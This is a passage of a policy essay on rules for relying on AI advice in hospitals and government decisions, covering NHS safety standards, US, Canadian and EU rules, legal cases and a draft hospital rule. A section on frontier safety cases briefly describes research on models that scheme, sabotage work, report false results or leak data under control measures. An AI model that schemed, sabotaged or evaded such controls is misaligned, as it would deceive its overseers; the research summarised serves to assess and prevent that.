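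Compliance has been poor. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. They received figures on 14,747 uses of digital products, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations gave details, only 17.3 per cent of these uses had a safety case under both standards, and 70.1 per cent had none on record. Only 13 of the 204 organisations that replied said that everything they used was fully covered. The products without a safety case were not necessarily dangerous, but organisations were using them even though nobody had shown that they were safe.

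The offshore rule and the NHS standards require similar documents, but hospitals don't need an outside body to accept theirs. Oskrochi and colleagues found no central system for monitoring compliance. Their follow-up study, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. In the original data, the average trust used 107 digital products, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. Many officers also had other jobs, so they had even less time for each product than this ratio implies.

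The standards are also less legally binding than the word "mandatory" suggests. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies are only required to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards, which took effect in July 2025, and since February 2026 that duty can be extended to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, and acknowledges that the present versions don't adequately address AI. Its consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026.

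The standards already apply to generative AI. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. A hospital needs its own safety case and must make sure the supplier has completed one. These requirements also apply to pilots, which can last four months at most. But suppliers certify themselves for the national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their paperwork is complete.

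The guidance also identifies a problem that was rare in older software. A doctor can type an instruction that takes the scribe beyond its intended purpose, perhaps by asking what diagnosis the conversation suggests. The safety case for note-taking does not cover diagnosis, even though the answer appears on the same screen. In a letter of 29 July, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England announced that some products which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The two standards matter more for those products because no device regulator will examine them. The letter makes users responsible for checking the output before they rely on it, and the Home Office's unchecked asylum summaries show how that can go wrong.

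*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) suggests using explanation tools to check whether a model's individual predictions match clinical reasoning, and including the results in the safety case. For language models, it accepts documentation of the training data and design as a substitute for explaining the system as a whole. This documentation may help reviewers spot hazards, but it gives little reason to trust a particular piece of advice.

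### Safety cases for frontier models

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make for a model's safety: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers and governments should use safety cases. They thought rudimentary ones were already feasible, but warned that opaque workings and open-ended uses make it hard to predict how a model might cause harm.

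In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a safety argument based on models' inability to cause harm. They tested models on stealth and on reasoning about their own situation, two skills they considered necessary for scheming, or pursuing hidden aims. No model showed worrying levels of either skill. The researchers argued that a model that fails such tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming.

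In January 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a sketch of a control argument for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak data. Testers get the model to attempt the leak, measure how often the safeguards stop it, and use the results to estimate the risk in real use.

In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the model probably lacked consistent dangerous goals and had limited ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. It rated the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but questioned parts of the argument and evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and committed to publishing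 broader risk reports regularly.

Researchers still disagree about how to build a safety case for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers at a British training centre for safe AI, tries to rebuild these cases on the practices of older safety-critical industries. Its worked example covers models that hide their aims and could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

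All of these documents concern severe harm that a model might cause or help someone else to cause, not whether its advice is right in an ordinary decision. A model could pass every test of sabotage and weapons knowledge and still advise sending home one heart-attack patient in ten. If the safety case argues that the model is incapable of causing catastrophe, a weaker model makes that argument easier to defend but gives worse medical advice. A developer's low-risk rating is therefore not a reason for a hospital to follow the model's advice.

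The claims overlap where a model might give bad advice on purpose. Another sketch from the UK AI Security Institute, by Buhl and colleagues in May 2025, comes closest to addressing reliability. It describes an AI research agent that could sabotage its employer's work by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers, and would then argue that it is mostly honest and will stay so in use. But an honest agent can still be mistaken, and the sketch assumes a setting where some errors are tolerable, which can't be assumed in an emergency department.

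### A case for relying on a model's advice

A reliability case would start from a decision instead of a model. Its top claim would name the decision, the people it affects and the practice it replaces, as the hospital's does. Its setting would need more detail than most developers' reports give about any one use, because small differences can matter a great deal. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares results on clinical questions when the models had different access to evidence:

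| What the models had to work with | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside sources | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary document search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Search run by an AI agent | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 94 per cent accuracy for a product that will get about 76 per cent right once it has to find its own evidence. The hospital also needs separate claims about overall errors and dangerous ones, as the last two rows show. The agent's search gave slightly more correct answers than the ordinary search, but also slightly more high-risk errors. Both differences could be due to chance, so a gatekeeper should not assume that the more accurate product is also safer.

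The evidence would have to cover the doctors and the model working together, and the tests would have to resemble real work closely enough that the model doesn't behave differently in them. Someone outside the vendor and the hospital should look for reasons the safety case might be wrong, and the body that accepts the case should lose nothing by refusing it.

No single organisation has all this information. The developer knows when the model changes and what data it was trained on. The vendor knows what instructions and search tools have been added to it, and only the hospital can measure how its doctors use the advice. Defence projects divide the work similarly, with one case for buying equipment and often another for operating it. The hospital could divide the work too if its contract obliged the developer and vendor to supply their parts of the case and report every change.

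A hospital with one overworked safety officer could not check those parts properly. The NHS compliance studies recommend combining central assessment with local management of risk. A national body could examine the vendor's case once and publish its conditions for accepting it. Each hospital would then have to show that it meets those conditions, and test whatever is different about its own patients, notes and staff.

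## Writing the rule: scope, exceptions, expiry and enforcement

A doctor on a night shift needs a short rule for what she may do with the model's advice, because she won't read a safety case. Her hospital needs the same rule to specify when that permission ends. Governments have written several such rules for their own staff, and some have been in force long enough to reveal their gaps.

### Covered decisions

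In the US, the "high-impact" duties in Vought's OMB memo apply only when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The memo lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, assessing prisoners for parole and deciding who gets benefits. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

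Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has a wider scope. It covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in an administrative decision. The Canadian government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision.

The EU's AI Act falls between the two. It lists high-risk uses, including decisions about who qualifies for public benefits, but exempts a listed system that doesn't materially influence the outcome, unless the system profiles people. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, design for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy before selling them. These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, which Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed them. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk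 AI systems*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to safety components built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Canadian wording is the easiest to apply. Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision process at all. A broad scope also covers trivial tools, but Canada requires very little of them.

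### Four grades of permitted use

Canada sorts decisions into four levels according to how much they affect people and whether the effects can be reversed. The text dated April 2023 sets these duties:

| Level of impact | Outside review | Who decides | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | None | The system may | Nobody |
| II (moderate) | One expert | The system may | Nobody |
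| III (high) | One expert | A human | The head of the department |
| IV (very high) | Two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A senior official of the programme that wants the system completes the assessment that sets the system's impact level, so the programme helps determine which requirements it must meet. The department must publish the result, which helps. In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed going a little further by having the official formally approve the assessment as well.

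These levels depend on the stakes. A default-exclusion rule needs a second scale, for what staff may do with an output given the evidence behind it. Four grades seem to be enough:

| Grade | What staff may do | What the proponent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Barred | Nothing; they decide without seeing the output | Nothing, since every untested use starts here |
| Lead only | Look for other evidence because of the output | That staff can find such evidence, and that false leads do little harm |
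| Advice with review | Weigh the output alongside their own judgement | The error rate of the staff and the system together |
| Relied on | Follow the output without checking it | Low rates of each serious error, for each group of people, from a trial in real use |

Detroit's police work under a "lead only" rule. In January 2020 officers arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, after facial recognition software matched a blurry frame of security video to his old driving licence photograph. He was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody. Besides the match, the police had an identification from a security contractor, who had picked him out of a set of photographs they showed her, but she had seen the thief only in the same video.

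A hypothetical search shows why her choice added so little. Suppose the software searches a million photographs, none of them of the thief, and wrongly matches one unrelated face in 100,000. It will return about ten people, all of whom look like the thief. If a witness then picks one of them out of a line-up, she confirms only that he looks like the thief, which is why he was in the line-up.

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit's officers may not arrest anyone solely on a facial recognition result, or solely on a line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold such a line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The limits on line-ups matter most, because a rule that merely asked for "additional evidence" would have allowed Williams's arrest. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit every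 case since 2017 in which police had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

### Ewert v. Canada and the people a tool was tested on

The evidence that a tool works has to cover the people the decision affects. Canada's Supreme Court dealt with this in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The federal prison service had assessed him with five standard tools that measure psychopathy or predict violent and sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on people who weren't Indigenous, and nobody had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. An inflated score could lead to stricter custody and a worse chance of parole.

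Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. A trial judge found in 2015 that the service had broken this duty. An appeals court reversed the decision because Ewert had not proved that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results in his case.

The Supreme Court restored the finding by seven votes to two. The government argued that the duty covered facts on file, such as an offender's record, but not scores that a psychologist derives from them. The majority held that scores are information too. It did not require Ewert to prove the tools inaccurate. The service had known for years that they might be biased, and kept using them without researching whether they were. The two dissenting judges read the provision as a duty to keep good records, which the service had met.

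Ewert also claimed that the tools violated his constitutional rights, and he lost. His equality claim, for instance, failed because the Court did not have enough evidence that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. So he won when the institution had to justify its tools, but lost on the same evidence when he had to show harm. A single prisoner could hardly have proved that harm, because doing so takes a study of thousands of people, which only the prison service could realistically run.

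The Court declared that the service had breached its duty. It said the service would have to do the research if it wanted to keep using the tools, and might have to stop using them depending on the results. This was a weak remedy because it did not bar the tools in the meantime, even though Ewert had been complaining since 2000. Under a duty to take "reasonable steps", a doubtful tool can stay in use while people argue about the steps, so a default-exclusion rule should take it out of use until the argument is settled.

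### Bars that developers set

AI developers restrict some uses of their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to give tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, or to automate high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, migration and policing without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review advice in health care, law and several other fields before it reaches consumers. In effect, these policies put a whole class of uses in the third grade, regardless of how well anyone has tested them. They require a reviewer but no evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes, and the developer seldom sees whether the review takes place.

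In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons because, he said, frontier models were "simply not reliable enough". (He also refused their use for mass surveillance of Americans, for different reasons.) His objection to autonomous weapons had the form of a default exclusion, since he thought such weapons might one day be important for defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

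The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it had no wish to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions and wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon did not reply that the models were reliable. When Anthropic refused to back down, the government ordered agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

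Both the developer and the government had a reasonable case for being the gatekeeper, since the developer knows more about how its model fails, and the government answers to voters and knows the mission. The Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and senior review of autonomous weapons, though the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapons. A developer's ban is also weak in practice because it binds only that developer's customers, who can buy from another company if they dislike it.

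### Expiry

If an approval never expires, the burden of noticing problems and objecting falls back on the people it affects. Most existing rules rely on a change to trigger a new review. The OMB memo requires reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes changes to the setting or purpose as well as the software. Canada's directive requires an updated assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

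Changes in purpose are easy to miss because the software looks the same. A new directive at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directs staff to share AI code and models across the government. Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomes the openness but warns in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that one office will adopt a model that another office reviewed for a different mission.

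The population can change too. Suppose the hospital's model errs on 4 per cent of patients under 80 and 12 per cent of older ones. If one patient in eight is over 80, its overall rate is 5 per cent. A large retirement village opens nearby, and soon half the patients are over 80. The rate is now

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%

If the share reached three-quarters, the model would be no better than the doctors' 10 per cent, assuming that figure had stayed the same, even though no one had changed the model's code. A fixed end date catches such drift even if no one has been watching for it, because the proponent has to submit recent figures or lose the approval.

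### Exceptions

Emergencies are the hardest exception to write because they leave people the least time to check an output. Article 46 of the EU's AI Act offers a usable model. If there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, police or civil protection authorities may use a high-risk system that has not passed its assessment, but they must request authorisation during or soon after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the outputs. Discarding the outputs can't undo a rescue or an arrest, but it does stop authorities from using an emergency to bring an unassessed system into ordinary use.

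A second exception covers settings where the alternative is worse. The OMB memo lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Comparing expected harm justifies the first ground. Suppose no doctor is available at night and a nurse with a checklist gets 15 per cent of decisions wrong. The hospital's untested model, with an expected error rate of 11 per cent, would improve on the nurse, though not on the doctors. But the hospital might then stop trying to hire a night doctor, so the exception needs an end date. It can also be limited to advice that would do less harm if wrong, by letting the nurse follow the model's advice to keep a patient in but not its advice to send one home.

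The third exception, for pilots, is the most useful because a rule that barred all untested use would also prevent the trials that could justify lifting it. The OMB memo exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where it can. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot and does not require anyone to learn from it. The EU's AI Act limits tests in real-world conditions to six months, which can be extended once by up to six more.

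In 2025, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI ran a trial of AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that worked in the background of the clinics' record system. At set points in a visit, it checked the clinician's notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant that the clinician should review a possible mistake before going on. The clinician still made every decision. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, and the study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Outside physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

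Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. They avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. At first, over a third of visits ended with red warnings unresolved, but that share fell to about a fifth after Penda coached clinicians and tracked their use of the tool.

A test on old records could not have shown any of this. The trial compared clinicians using the software with the care that patients would otherwise have received, so it meets the requirement for the third grade. It does not support a higher grade, because nobody followed the tool without review. The raters judged clinicians' notes, so the tool could have appeared to prevent errors when it had only prompted better notes. The share of patients who later reported not feeling better was 3.8 per cent with the tool and 4.3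 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, so an independent check would be worth having before another clinic relied on it, particularly given the harmful recommendations that Agweyu and colleagues found in Kenya.

### Records and sanctions

A hospital can't audit advice that nobody wrote down, so its rule should require the records needed to measure how often doctors catch errors. Auditors may also need the software. Under Canada's directive, contracts to license commercial systems must give departments every released version and let the government test the software and have outside parties audit it. A clause like that would have helped the sub-postmasters who were prosecuted on Horizon's figures.

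American federal staff have looser record-keeping duties. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, but an output may become one if, for example, the agency relies on it to make a decision.

Sanctions vary even more. The OMB memo requires agencies to stop non-compliant uses but creates no rights for the public, so anyone harmed by such a tool can't sue under the memo. Canada's Treasury Board can impose any measures it considers appropriate under its financial powers. Ewert could go to court because his right came from a statute, and a judge can enforce the rule protecting Detroit's residents for now. The EU's Act will allow fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties.

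The sanction that best fits the rule's purpose is to make the decision again without the output. This directly helps the person affected and is enough of a burden for the institution to notice. It comes too late for anyone who has already been deported or has died at home, so a rule for such decisions also needs checks beforehand.

### How such rules fail

A rule can require review that nobody has time for. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, and report back. This is at least candid about the lack of review, and it may be the better system for low-stakes work. An agency that has staff sign off on outputs they haven't read gets the protection of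 neither human review nor monitoring.

A sign of this failure is that reviewers rarely disagree with the model. With an accurate model and the catch rates assumed earlier for the hospital's doctors, a doctor who really reviewed the advice would disagree with it about five times in 100, so the chance of her agreeing 100 times in a row is under 1 per cent. Such a run could also mean that she had easy patients, but it is a good reason to test whether she is signing blindly by giving her past cases with planted errors.

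**A lead can become the only ground for a decision.** This happened to Williams, and again in 2023 to Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. In both cases, a line-up followed a facial recognition match. An auditor can check for this by crossing out the match and everything that came from it, then asking whether the rest of the file would justify the arrest. In a hospital, the equivalent is a discharge note whose only reason is that the model flagged no problem.

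**Relabelling as low-stakes.** US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with the OMB memo. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some agencies had complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 uses and withdrew four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy instead relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled one. Several departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had posted no update.

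Some of these changes were probably right. Energy's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that mostly isn't used to make decisions about people. The pattern at the Department of Health and Human Services is harder to explain. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* counted two of the department's nearly 450 uses as high-impact, compared with 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. One tool that lost its label organises data about children whom border officers have separated from their parents. The department said the tool only extracts data and isn't a principal basis for decisions. But if it omits a parent's name, a later decision may be based on the incomplete record.

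Government agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses in 2025 and labelled 12 per cent of them high-impact. They presumed another 110 to be high-impact and then decided that they weren't, roughly one for every four that kept the label. In August 2026 the government's personnel office encouraged more of these reversals. Its memo, described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), advises that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. The office argues that the decision is then justified by the official's review. That would be fair if the review were as thorough as described, but labelling the tool not high-impact also removes the duty to test it, and with it a chance to find out whether the review is that thorough. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI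 on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, makes the same complaint about Homeland Security's surveillance tools. Signs of relabelling are that the label changes but the work doesn't, or that the stated reason would fit almost any tool.

The OMB memo requires each waiver to cover one specific system, rest on a written risk assessment and be recertified every year. The agency must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop's survey at the April deadline found only one waiver in use, at a national laboratory, for a search tool that wasn't labelled high-impact.

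The Homeland Security directive of September 2026 is much looser. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman told FedScoop. He noted that the waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices and has no end date. The OMB memo's limits should still apply to high-impact uses, but they don't stop the officer from waiving prohibitions that exist only in the department's directive. The National Archives allows its officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Warning signs include waivers that name no particular system, repeat the same reasons or outlast the problem that justified them.

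By the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of the largest US agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official told FedScoop. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that, under the Archives' guidance, use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to assess a claimant and writes up the answer as her own view may not think of this as relying on the chatbot, and the case file won't show that she used it.

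Network logs may show thousands of visits to a chatbot from a department that reports no use, or an anonymous survey may uncover habits missing from the files. Harsh penalties can widen this gap between reported and actual use by giving staff a reason to hide what they do. A hospital will probably learn more if it forgives people who report themselves promptly and offers them an approved tool for the work they used the chatbot for.

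### A draft rule for the hospital

The limits in clause 4 are based on the doctors' performance. The doctors err in 10 per cent of cases and wrongly send home 2 per cent of patients, and a model that did no better would have less than a 5 per cent chance of meeting either limit. A model that erred in 5 per cent of cases and wrongly sent home 0.5 per cent of patients would have about a five in six chance of meeting both.

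1. **Scope.** This rule covers every decision to keep an emergency patient in or send the patient home, if anyone involved sees an AI output about that patient first. It applies whatever the maker says the product is for.
2. **Default.** Staff may not consult an AI output for these decisions until the safety committee approves the product for a grade of use below. The proponent must prove its case. Nobody who sells the product, or whose budget depends on it, may sit on the committee.
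3. **Lead only.** An output may prompt an extra test or a second opinion. It may not be a reason to skip one, or count as a reason for the decision. The proponent must show that the department has the staff and equipment to follow up the leads.
4. **Advice with review.** Doctors must record their own decision before they see the advice. On 400 recent patients of this hospital, the model must make no more than 28 errors, including no more than three wrongful discharges. Outside specialists must judge the right answers. A separate test with planted errors must show that doctors who use the advice err less often than doctors alone. Approval excludes any group of patients whom the tests did not adequately cover.
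5. **Relied on.** Staff may follow advice without review only after a randomised trial of at least 4,600 patients has shown that this leads to fewer wrongful discharges and no more deaths.
6. **Expiry.** Approval names one version, with its settings. It ends after 12 months, or sooner if the version, the task or the mix of patients changes materially. The product then returns to clause 2.
7. **No doctor available.** If no doctor can assess a patient in time, a nurse may follow an unapproved product's advice to keep the patient in, but never its advice to send the patient home. The medical director must review each use within 24 hours. This permission lasts seven days, and only the committee may renew it.
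8. **Trials.** The committee may allow a trial of an unapproved product for up to six months. The trial must have a comparison group, a stopping rule set in advance, and a way for patients to decline. A doctor decides every case, except in a trial under clause 5, which may start only after the product has met clause 4.
9. **Records.** Staff must record the version, the advice, the doctor's first and final decisions, and the reasons. The hospital must tell patients that it used AI and how to ask for another doctor's opinion.
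10. **Waivers.** The committee may waive a requirement for one named product, for a stated reason and for no more than 90 days. It must publish the waiver. It may not waive clauses 2, 9 or 11.
11. **Enforcement.** An auditor from outside the department must check a random sample of cases and the network logs every month. If staff used an output in breach of this rule, another doctor must promptly decide again without it, and the hospital must contact any patient who has gone home. Staff who report their own breach within a week will not face discipline for it. If a department conceals breaches, the committee must withdraw its approvals.
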